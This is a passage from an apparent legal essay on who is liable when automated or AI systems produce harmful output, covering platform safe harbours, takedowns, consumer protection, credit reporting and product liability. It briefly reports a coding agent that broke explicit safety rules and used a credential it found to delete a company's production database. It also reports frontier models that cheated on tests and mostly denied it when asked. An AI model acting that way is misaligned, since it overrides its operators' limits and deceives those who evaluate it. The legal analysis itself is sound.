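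The critics are right about knowledge. The judge wrote that "even a cursory look" would have aroused suspicion, but on Meta's account, perhaps nobody looked. An advertisement's absurdity doesn't show that anyone saw it, even if it is good evidence that anyone who did understood it. His reasoning fits negligence much better, and he allowed a negligence claim to proceed too. He also suggested that Meta might have acquired knowledge when a scammer typed a request into Advantage+ Creative, but that would mean Meta knows everything its users ask its software to do.

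*Bouck* is weak authority on both points. The judge was assuming the allegations to be true, and in June he dismissed the case because a federal securities statute bars this kind of state-law claim about misstatements in securities sales. The victims had argued that Meta made false statements in order to defeat its section 230 defence, and that argument brought their claim within the securities statute. Another judge in the same court dismissed two similar cases for the same reason in July.

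Even a good section 230 defence may now take longer to succeed. According to *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026), the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* in August 2026 that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge rejects the defence. Whether an AI tool materially contributed to a post is often a disputed question of fact, so a company could have to go to trial before an appeals court considers the defence.

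### Copyright and "red flag" knowledge

Section 230 does not apply to intellectual property claims. Copyright has a separate safe harbour, section 512, which Congress enacted in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Section 512 protects a host from damages for infringing material that it stores at a user's direction, if the host does not know about the infringement. A host that acquires actual knowledge, or becomes aware of facts that make infringement apparent (which lawyers call red flags), must promptly remove the material. It must also respond to proper notices from copyright owners and have a policy of terminating repeat infringers, but it does not have to monitor what users upload.

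Courts have read "red flag" knowledge narrowly, although the term suggests constructive knowledge. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the Second Circuit required the host to have been aware of facts that would have made the specific infringement obvious to a reasonable person. A host that knew such facts can't defend itself by saying it failed to recognise the infringement, but general awareness of infringement is not enough. According to *Disney Enterprises v. Hotfile* (2013), from the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, YouTube avoided a finding of awareness in *Viacom* despite an internal survey suggesting that 75 to 80 per cent of its content was infringing.

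Hotfile, an online storage service, tried to benefit from this rule. One of its engineers wrote in an email that it was legally safe because "we don't know what is up there on our site", and that ten days after a report, "we pretend we don't know". The company lost the safe harbour anyway. It failed the condition on repeat infringers because it had received about eight million notices and had not acted against the users responsible. The judge also held it vicariously liable. Vicarious liability depends on profiting from infringement that one could control and does not require knowledge.

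### Who makes an automatic copy

Section 512 would not protect an operator whose own AI agent copies a photograph into a review, because no outside user directed the storage. The operator would face a claim for direct infringement, which requires no proof of intent, as Thompson Coburn's *Supreme Court Confirms Indirect Copyright Liability Standard* (2026) explains. But courts have limited direct liability for automatic systems through the volition rule.

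Knowledge-based safe harbours for platforms began with *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995). A critic of Scientology had posted the church's texts to an online discussion group, and the servers of Netcom, an internet provider, copied them automatically. The judge held that Netcom had not directly infringed, because direct liability required "some element of volition or causation", which was missing when someone else had merely used Netcom's system. He left open whether Netcom was liable for contributing to the infringement after the church complained.

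In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), usually called *Cablevision*, customers recorded television programmes on hard drives at the cable company's premises. The Second Circuit held that the customer who pressed the button made the copy. It compared Cablevision to a shop that lets customers use its photocopiers. A shop whose employee makes copies on request is different, the court said, because the employee chooses to operate the machine, while Cablevision's equipment carried out customers' commands automatically.

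Volition here means causing the copy, and does not require knowing that it is unlawful. The review firm cannot attribute the copying to a customer, since it started the agent for its own purposes. Mukherjee and Chang describe a harder case, in which a user requests a market report and the agent's subordinate programs copy protected material. Cablevision's customer chose the programme to record, but this user chose neither the works nor the copying, and nor did the operator. A court could reasonably hold the operator responsible because it supplied a system that selects what to copy, unlike the systems in Netcom and Cablevision.

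The US Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) greatly strengthened the position of companies that merely assist somebody else's infringement. Cox had terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, while disconnecting hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. It argued that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement identified to it. The majority did not need to decide whether those measures were adequate, because it treated inducement and providing a service tailored to infringement as the only grounds for such liability, whatever the provider knows. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that this seemingly rejects the older test of knowledge plus material contribution.

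Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win, but thought the majority had made the safe harbour obsolete. In her view, a provider could now sell a connection, without being liable, to a customer who announces that his last provider cut him off for years of piracy. The majority answered that section 512 only creates defences and does not make anyone liable. Sotomayor would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge, as when a man hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody with it. She found no such intent on Cox's part.

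In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, Perkins Coie still expects most providers to follow the DMCA's rules as an extra layer of protection. That seems sensible for hosts, because they can face claims for direct or vicarious infringement that *Cox* did not decide.

### Takedown notices that no person checked

Copyright owners also use programs to scan the internet and send takedown notices. Each notice must state a "good faith belief" that the owner, its agent or the law has not authorised the use. Under section 512(f), anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice is liable for the resulting damage. When no person reviews a notice before the program sends it, perhaps nobody holds the belief it states.

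*Lenz v. Universal* began with a 29-second home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. Universal had it removed from YouTube, and the child's mother, Stephanie Lenz, sued. In September 2015 the Ninth Circuit held that a copyright owner must consider fair use, the American exception for uses such as criticism and parody, before sending a takedown notice. The test is the owner's subjective belief, so an owner who honestly but mistakenly concludes that a use is not fair is not liable for sending the notice.

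The original opinion also reassured companies that send notices in bulk. It said that considering fair use "need not be searching or intensive" and that computer algorithms appeared to be "a valid and good faith middle ground". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2016), the court imagined a program making the first cut and people reviewing the little that remained. The Ninth Circuit dropped this passage, which had run to nearly two pages, from the amended opinion it issued the following March, *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp* (2016), according to WilmerHale's *"Dancing Baby" Decision Affects DMCA Notice-and-Takedown Provision* (2016). The amended opinion kept the duty to consider fair use.

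The deletion cost companies their best authority for the view that running a program counts as considering fair use, but it did not make automated notices unlawful. A Universal employee had reviewed Lenz's video, so the judges did not need to discuss algorithms.

The Hotfile dispute tested automation more directly. Warner Bros., one of the studios suing Hotfile, had used software to find and remove files from Hotfile's service, and Hotfile counterclaimed that Warner did not own some of them. In a brief made public after the case, Warner Bros. (2014) argued that section 512(f) requires actual, subjective knowledge and does not require manual review. It also said it saw no evidence that people would have been more accurate. According to Courthouse News, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, replied that Warner was claiming it could "arrange to be willfully blind" to its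 own mistakes.

According to Techdirt's *Warner Bros. Has To Reveal The Process* (2014), the judge found enough evidence for a jury and let the counterclaim proceed. Hotfile then settled, so no jury decided whether confidence in a program amounts to a good-faith belief about a particular file. Warner's reading of "knowingly" is the natural one, but it leaves the person whose file is removed without a remedy for most automated errors. That person has a better argument under the other half of the rule. If nobody considered the file and the program could not consider fair use, the sender arguably misrepresented that it held any belief at all, and it knew how its own program worked.

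### The neutral host in European law

Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) protects a host from liability for information "provided by a recipient of the service", meaning a user. To qualify, the host must have no actual knowledge of illegal content. Against a claim for damages, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it has that knowledge or awareness, it must act promptly to keep the protection. The DSA took this rule from the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, along with a ban on requiring hosts to monitor everything they store.

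The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) also requires the host to be neutral. In *Google France* (2010), luxury brands complained that Google sold their names as search keywords to advertisers, including sellers of imitations. The court held that Google could rely on the protection if its conduct was "merely technical, automatic and passive", so that it neither knew nor controlled what it stored. Google could charge for advertisements and keep the protection, but it might lose it by helping to write the advertiser's message. By that standard, a tool like Advantage+ Creative would put a host's protection at risk in Europe as well.

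*L'Oréal v eBay* (2011) applied the condition to an online marketplace. eBay would lose its protection for particular offers if it had promoted them or helped sellers present them better. Even a neutral marketplace would lose protection if it knew of facts from which a diligent business would have realised that the offers were illegal. This standard is more demanding than American red-flag knowledge in one respect, because the CJEU included facts that a host uncovers through its own investigations.

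Ten years later, in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the court held that automatically indexing videos and recommending them to users did not give YouTube knowledge of specific illegal ones. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, reads the judgment as suggesting that automated curation is compatible with neutrality.

In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, the court applied data protection law to the same kind of business. An unidentified person had posted an advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other sites had already copied it. Under the older approach, the prompt removal would have been a strong defence.

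The CJEU held that Russmedia was a "controller" of the woman's data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), jointly with the advertiser, partly because its terms allowed it to exploit the advertisements for its own purposes. According to the CJEU's summary (2026), a marketplace that "knows or ought to know" that users generally post sensitive data must identify such advertisements before publication and check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. A marketplace that breaches these duties cannot rely on the hosting exemption. General knowledge, which was insufficient in *Viacom*, is enough here to require a system of checks.

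Commentators disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. VISCHER's *ECJ Russmedia ruling* (2025) argues that seeing it as the end of the hosting exemption misunderstands the reasoning, while Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) accepts that both broad and narrow readings are possible. The exemption remains available for claims outside data protection. Woods points out that the court relied on wording in the old directive that the DSA does not repeat, and that UK courts may consider the judgment but need not follow it.

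The legal network GALA also warns that a platform which checks content in advance may no longer be neutral enough for protection under Article 6 of the DSA. Article 7 largely resolves this concern by providing that a host does not lose its protection solely because it takes measures, diligently and in good faith, to comply with the law.

A service that composes text has trouble qualifying for the safe harbour even if it is neutral, because Article 6 covers information from a user and the DSA's recitals exclude information that the provider itself supplies. The Munich court's view that an AI Overview is Google's own content leads to the same result. In *Google France*, automation suggested that Google had no control over the advertisers' words, but a company that runs a text generator has more control over the output than anyone else, even if it never reads it. The difficult cases will mix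 users' words with generated text, as when a shop automatically summarises its customers' reviews. The shop could reasonably claim protection for a sentence quoted from a customer, but not for a product defect that none of the reviews mentioned.

### An agent on somebody else's platform

Suppose the small firm's agent also posts its review of the builder on a large map service, using an account that the firm opened. In the United States, section 230 protects the map service because another person provided the information, and that person is the firm, not the agent. Techdirt reports that the Ninth Circuit took a similar view of hacking law in August 2026, holding that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing". The map service keeps its protection even if it does nothing after the builder complains, but the firm has no such protection for words that its own agent wrote.

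In the EU, the map service would have to act once it received a sufficiently precise complaint. If it removed the review, it would normally have to send the account holder its reasons. But if the agent also handles the account's messages, it could receive those reasons without anyone at the firm reading them, and could post the accusation again elsewhere.

The map service's position would be weaker if it had supplied the agent. A platform that offers a button for generating reviews would be helping to write them, as Meta allegedly did with the advertisements in *Bouck*, so the builder could argue that the map service and the firm were both providers.

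Otherwise the builder has to pursue the firm, which may be hard to identify from a username. In an American court he could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the judge to order the map service to disclose who opened the account. He would often have to show first that his claim had some merit. The records might not identify anyone if the firm had registered with a false name and a disposable email address.

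## Consumer protection and automated statements to customers

A business whose software answers its own customers is speaking for itself, so safe harbours that cover other people's statements rarely protect it. Showing that nobody knew the answer was wrong also helps the business less, because consumer protection law focuses mainly on how a statement affects the customer. What the seller knew usually matters only when a regulator wants to punish the seller or recover money.

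### Deception without intent

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably on a point that affects their choices. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026), who directs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, gave the example of car buyers, who don't need to understand the engine but do need to know the full price. The seller's state of mind is not part of the test, and courts have long held that the FTC need not prove an intent to deceive.

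Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot tells customers that returns are free, when the shop charges $80. The FTC could obtain an order against the shop even if no employee had seen the answer and the shop had given the chatbot the correct policy.

But the FTC cannot fine the shop for a first violation of section 5 alone. Congress reserved civil penalties, now more than $50,000 per violation, for sellers who had some warning. If a seller breaks a specific FTC rule, such as the 2024 rule against fake customer reviews, the government must prove that the seller had "actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibited it. Knowledge fairly implied is a form of constructive knowledge, based on what a reasonable person in the seller's position would have known. If the FTC relies instead on an earlier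 decision against a different company, it must prove actual knowledge. A company that disobeys a final order addressed to it can be penalised regardless of what it knew.

Refunds can also depend on a mental element. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the FTC's usual method of recovering consumers' money. Where no specific rule applies, the agency must now first win an administrative order and then satisfy a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". The furniture shop could answer that a reasonable shopkeeper would not have known about the chatbot's false statement, at least until customers complained. The FTC can stop an automated falsehood without proving fault, but it will often struggle to recover money for it.

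Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, courts can order a trader to stop misleading consumers without proof of intention or negligence. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company had told a customer the wrong end date for a period he had paid for, and he ended up paying two suppliers at once. The CJEU held that a single wrong answer to a single customer could be a misleading practice, even if it was unintentional. A chatbot's wrong answer would probably be treated the same way. In the United Kingdom, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 allows the competition regulator to fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, whether or not the company intended to. In a criminal prosecution for misleading consumers, a trader can defend itself by showing that it took all reasonable precautions.

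### Air Canada's chatbot

Only the FTC can enforce section 5, so customers who want to sue have to rely on other statutes or on general claims such as breach of contract and negligent misrepresentation. The best-known chatbot case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), was a negligent misrepresentation claim before British Columbia's small-claims tribunal.

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that a customer who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to another page of the site, which stated that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused his application. In February 2023 an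 employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot", but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member, replied that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The argument would have been weak even if a human employee had given the answer, because employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work.

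To succeed, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it had carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, that he had reasonably relied on it, and that he had lost money as a result. Rivers found that an airline owes its customers a duty to take reasonable care that its statements are accurate, and that Air Canada had failed to do so. He pointed out that the airline had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one against the other.

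Those points are good reasons why Moffatt was entitled to believe the chatbot, but they do not show what Air Canada should have done differently, such as testing the answers before launch. However, Air Canada had given the tribunal no information about the kind of chatbot it used, and the decision mentions no evidence of any checks. In *Walters*, by contrast, OpenAI had expert evidence of its precautions. When a company offers no evidence of care, negligence can work much like strict liability.

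The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. (Rivers appears to have added up the two fares incorrectly, which cost Moffatt C$10.)

The case has attracted far more attention than a small-claims ruling normally would. In an email to other private-law specialists, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. The case may not involve unreviewed output. Moffatt used the chatbot 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many customer-service chatbots selected from answers that people had written in advance. If an Air Canada employee wrote the misleading sentence, the case is an ordinary one about a mistake on a website.

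Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 rules out a version of Air Canada's argument. A company accused of breaking the state's consumer protection laws cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI "made the violative statement" or carried out the unlawful act. A later section covers California's similar bar on blaming an AI's autonomy.

Utah's rule prevents a business from blaming its chatbot for what it tells customers, but it does not establish that the business had any required knowledge or intent. The state's main consumer statute lists deceptive practices that a supplier commits only if it acts "knowingly or intentionally". If a Utah shop's chatbot invented a returns policy, the shop could still argue that nobody there knew about it.

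### A lawyer who had not read the letters

An operator who sends out unreviewed output usually knows at least that nobody reviewed it. The Second Circuit found that enough to make a lawyer liable in *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993).

Christ Clomon received a series of letters demanding payment of a debt of less than $10. They carried the letterhead and a copy of the signature of Philip Jackson, a lawyer who worked part-time as general counsel to a debt-collection agency. The agency's computers produced about a million letters a year in his name. Jackson had approved the templates and the general procedure for sending the letters, but he had not looked at Clomon's file and did not see individual letters before they went out.

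The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act prohibits a debt collector from falsely representing that a letter comes from a lawyer. The Second Circuit held that Jackson broke this rule because his signature on the letters implied that he had considered Clomon's case and formed an opinion about it. The letters would have been misleading even if Clomon owed the full debt.

This reasoning avoids the difficulty with general knowledge that defeated Walters. Jackson knew he had not reviewed *any* of the letters, so the implied claim of review was false every time, and a low error rate in the underlying debts would not have helped him. In 1996 the Fourth Circuit upheld civil penalties against another collection agency and a lawyer whose name appeared on its mass-produced letters. It applied the test of knowledge fairly implied and concluded that a reasonable debt collector would have known the practice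 was illegal.

The review website in the invented case could have the same problem. If its agent describes the builder's work as though the writer had hired him, the review falsely implies that a customer wrote it. The firm knows that every such review is false in this way, whether or not the agent also invents a criminal conviction. The FTC's rule on fake reviews prohibits a business from creating consumer reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, so the firm could face civil penalties if the rule covered its site.

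The statute applied in *Clomon* specifically mentions lawyers, but under general consumer law the implied claim of human review would have to matter to the customer. Patients care whether a doctor has looked at their scan, and a policyholder whose insurer writes that "our specialists have reviewed your claim" would probably care whether any specialist had. Few people mind whether a human read a parcel delivery notice before it was sent, even if it is signed with a person's name.

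A disclosure can prevent a false impression of human review. In *Greco v. Trauner, Cohen & Thomas* (2005), the Second Circuit accepted a law firm's collection letter that clearly stated that no lawyer had yet personally reviewed the account. Such a disclosure would not correct other false statements in the same message, such as a misstated returns policy.

### Matching customers to a terrorist list

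In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealer in California. The dealer obtained his credit report from TransUnion, one of the largest American credit-reporting agencies. The report contained an alert that his name matched names on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people American businesses may not deal with. The dealer refused to sell him the car, and his wife bought it instead.

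Ramirez was not on the list. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names, without using dates of birth to rule people out. In his dissent in the Supreme Court case *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), Justice Thomas observed that the company could not confirm that a single alert it had sold was accurate.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files contained such alerts. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires agencies to follow reasonable procedures to assure the "maximum possible accuracy" of their reports. A claimant can recover only actual losses if the agency was negligent, but if it acted wilfully, each claimant can receive between $100 and $1,000 without proving any loss, and a jury can add punitive damages.

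In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that "wilfully" covers reckless violations as well as knowing ones. The case concerned insurers that had not told some new customers that their credit reports had affected their premiums. A company is reckless if it runs a substantially greater risk of breaking the law than a merely careless reading of the statute would create. Safeco had misread the statute, but its reading had some basis in an unclear text, so it was not reckless.

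*Safeco* describes recklessness as involving a risk that is "either known or so obvious that it should be known". This standard is more objective than the *Model Penal Code*'s, and it covers a company that never thought about an obvious risk, a situation the Court left open in *SuperValu*. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an operator therefore cannot count on improving its legal position by not testing its software.

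TransUnion also had warning from an earlier case. In 2005 it had attached the same kind of alert to Sandra Cortez's credit report, though she was decades older than the woman on the Treasury list. A jury found that the company had acted wilfully, and the Third Circuit upheld the finding in 2010. TransUnion made some changes afterwards, including describing the alerts as possible matches, but it still compared only names.

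The jury in Ramirez's case also found that TransUnion had acted wilfully. It awarded each of the 8,185 people $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, or about $60 million in total. The Ninth Circuit reduced the punitive damages to $3,936.88 each, four times the statutory damages, cutting the total to about $40 million.

This result did not require anyone at TransUnion to have held any belief about Ramirez. The statute imposed a duty about procedures, and people at the company had chosen the procedure and kept its main flaw after losing a lawsuit over it. The jury could therefore assess wilfulness from those decisions.

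The Supreme Court then voted five to four to reduce the number of people who could sue. It held that a claimant in federal court must have suffered a concrete harm, even if Congress has provided for damages without proof of loss. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 class members to businesses during the period covered by the case, and those people could sue over its procedures for ensuring accuracy. The other 6,332 could not, because there was no proof that any business had received their alerts. The majority compared those alerts to a defamatory letter left in the writer's desk drawer. Only Ramirez could sue over the confusing format of TransUnion's letters to consumers.

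The Court did not overturn the finding of wilfulness. Its ruling would help an operator whose AI agent had written false notes about customers, but only if the agent had never sent them to anyone, such as a landlord or a bank.

### The FTC's view of tools that misbehave

In September 2024 the FTC announced a settlement with Rytr, which sold an AI writing service. One of its features wrote customer reviews, and the FTC objected that subscribers could use it to produce fakes. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, he argued that a practice is unfair only if it is proven to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot avoid, and that possible misuse by subscribers was not enough. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, adds that Ferguson would hold the provider of a tool with lawful uses liable only if it knew, or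 had reason to know, that the customer would put it to an illegal use. Ferguson later became chairman, and in December 2025 the agency cancelled its order against Rytr.

On 25 September 2026, two years after his dissent, Ferguson spoke at a Reuters event in Austin about AI agents that had reportedly escaped human control. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) reported his warning that the people who operate such systems are accountable, not the tools. Brinsa quotes his promise to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson said that nobody asks what to do about a tool when it does what somebody told it to do.

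Ferguson's two positions are compatible, though he seems to have become much stricter in the two years between them. Rytr was a developer whose subscribers might deceive people, so it made sense to ask what the company knew about them. The Austin remarks were about a company's own use of its software. If that software misleads the company's customers, no independent wrongdoer is involved, and section 5 does not require knowledge. On the day of the Rytr dissent, Ferguson supported a case against DoNotPay, which had made deceptive claims about what its own AI could do.

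His description of a tool that does what somebody told it to do is too simple for some incidents, though. Brinsa describes how in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, in about nine seconds. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it. It was able to delete the database because it had found a credential that allowed the deletion, and the cloud platform did not require confirmation. The company had not told the agent to delete the database, but people had left the credential where the agent could find it.

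If an agent misleads customers, the operator cannot defend against a section 5 deception claim by showing that it instructed the agent not to. Those instructions could matter a great deal to civil penalties, where the government has to establish what the operator knew or should have known. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need detailed logs of who authorised each task, what permissions they granted and what limits they enforced. Keeping such logs is sensible, but Brinsa is right that no rule or court ruling backs Ferguson's remarks. Zweifel-Keegan cites reports that the FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR, which may provide the first test.

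### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

Much of the states' litigation against OpenAI concerns what the company told the public about ChatGPT. The mental element is easier to investigate for these statements because OpenAI's staff wrote the advertisements and safety pages, and a court can ask what they knew.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of promoting ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it often gave false or dangerous information. The complaint alleges several mental elements. Under Florida law, an act is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment, so the basic claim requires no intent. Civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation apply only if the violation was "willful", which the Florida statute defines to include cases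 where the defendant *should* have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

Wilfulness under Florida's statute can therefore mean little more than negligence, while under the Fair Credit Reporting Act it requires at least recklessness. A reader who sees a headline that a state has accused OpenAI of wilful deception cannot tell from it which standard the state has to meet.

Florida also alleges more serious states of mind, claiming that OpenAI actually knew its statements were false and that Altman's conduct was both reckless and wilful. In a count based on children's privacy, it alleges that OpenAI has "actual knowledge" that children under 13 use ChatGPT, a phrase from a federal statute that protects their data. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* lists fraudulent misrepresentation, negligence and strict liability among the other claims.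 Pleading this many alternatives is normal in American litigation, and the state can still win penalties if it fails to prove actual knowledge. On 28 September it asked for a temporary injunction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they allege that the company misled people into thinking that ChatGPT underwent adequate safety testing, and that the harms to teenagers and the harms from AI agents were foreseeable. Idaho also calls the company's behaviour "reckless" in its complaint. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

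The eight states' suits are not fully independent, because the states share lawyers and their complaints contain large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). But the states' statutes differ. Iowa's attorney general can seek an injunction or reimbursement without proving that the defendant knew a claim was false. Kansas prohibits certain false representations made "knowingly or with reason to know", and Arkansas's list of deceptive practices includes knowingly making a false representation. The same paragraph about OpenAI's safety testing could therefore be enough in one state's complaint but inadequate in another's.

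When she announced the Iowa suit, Attorney General Brenna Bird quoted Altman's recent remark that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports her reply that the attorneys general "refuse to accept that". The remark is useful evidence that Altman knew ChatGPT carried risks, but any manufacturer of cars or medicines could say something similar. To prove recklessness, a state would have to show that he knew about a particular risk and that taking it was unjustifiable. To prove deception, it would have to compare what OpenAI told customers about that risk with the actual risk.

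Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman under its consumer protection laws (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). California sued in November, alleging deceptive safety claims and public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Several of the suits against OpenAI also attack ChatGPT's design, which raises questions of product liability.

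OpenAI's internal documents are likely to be the most important evidence on the deception claims. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings. If an executive read such a warning and then approved an advertisement that contradicted it, Florida would have strong evidence of actual knowledge. If the warning reached the right department but nobody opened it, the state could still argue that OpenAI should have known, which is all that Florida's penalty provision requires.

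## Product liability and negligence

A product liability claim is about how a company designed, built and labelled a product, so the claimant does not have to prove that anyone knew about the particular output that caused the damage. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a piece of wood flew out of a home workshop machine and struck William Greenman on the forehead, because the screws holding the machine together could not withstand ordinary vibration. California's Supreme Court held the manufacturer strictly liable, so Greenman did not have to show that it had been careless or that anyone there had foreseen his accident.

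Under this approach, when an AI agent wrongly deletes a file, the deletion is evidence about the agent's design. The agent may have chosen to delete the file, but people decided whether it could do so without asking, what warnings its users would see and what tests it had to pass before release.

### Three kinds of defect

American courts recognise three kinds of product defect, which the American Law Institute defined in its 1998 restatement of product liability law. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, such as a cracked lemonade bottle, and the maker is liable even if it took all possible care. A design defect is present in every unit. The claimant must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. A product can also be defective if it lacks a reasonable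 warning about a foreseeable risk.

Most complaints about AI agents concern design. A claimant might argue, for example, that an agent should have required a person's approval before deleting anything. Failure to warn is a less natural claim for someone who never used the agent. The builder in the invented case never did, so a better warning would have helped him only if it had changed how the review firm behaved.

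Manufacturing defects seem rare in software, because every copy is the same. But Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer's care irrelevant. This works well when the data departs from the developer's own specification. In the earlier example of the trading firm, an outdated copy of the securities statutes got into the training material by accident, like a crack in a bottle. But if a developer trains on unfiltered web pages because they are cheap, it has built the model it intended, and its choice of data looks like a design decision.

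### Where knowledge comes back

Design and warning claims are less strict than the phrase "strict liability" suggests, because they usually depend on whether the risk was foreseeable. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case about failure to warn, California's Supreme Court allowed the manufacturer to raise the state-of-the-art defence, which argues that nobody could have known of the danger when the product was sold. The defence depends on what the best scientific knowledge of the time would have revealed rather than what the manufacturer's staff had read, so the law holds the manufacturer to a form of constructive knowledge.

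A developer would now struggle to claim that nobody knew agents break rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cyber tasks and found that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. The defence is more plausible for a kind of failure that no test had yet uncovered.

Some states, including California, also let a claimant prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test does not depend on what the maker could have foreseen, but consumers may have few settled expectations about how an AI agent behaves.

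Punitive damages require a much guiltier state of mind. One way to obtain them in California is to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, despicable conduct in wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or senior manager must have been personally at fault or have approved the conduct. *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) concerned a Ford Pinto that burst into flames when another car hit it from behind. Crash tests had revealed the weakness of the fuel system, cheap fixes were available, and there was evidence that senior managers knew this and still went ahead with the car. An appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages. The claimants' case for punitive damages would have been much weaker if the test reports had gone unread.

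### When the harm comes from words

These rules apply only if a product caused the harm, and American courts have long refused to treat the information in a book as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom pickers who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* needed liver transplants after eating what they had gathered. The Ninth Circuit rejected their claim against the publisher, partly because strict liability for ideas could discourage people from sharing them. It distinguished earlier cases that had treated aeronautical charts as products, comparing the charts to a compass, and suggested that software that failed to produce its intended result might also be a product.

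A chatbot resembles both the book and the compass. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app for conversing with invented characters. In May, Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas and expressions in its conversations. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and of any way for users to exclude indecent content. Google also remained a defendant, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component.

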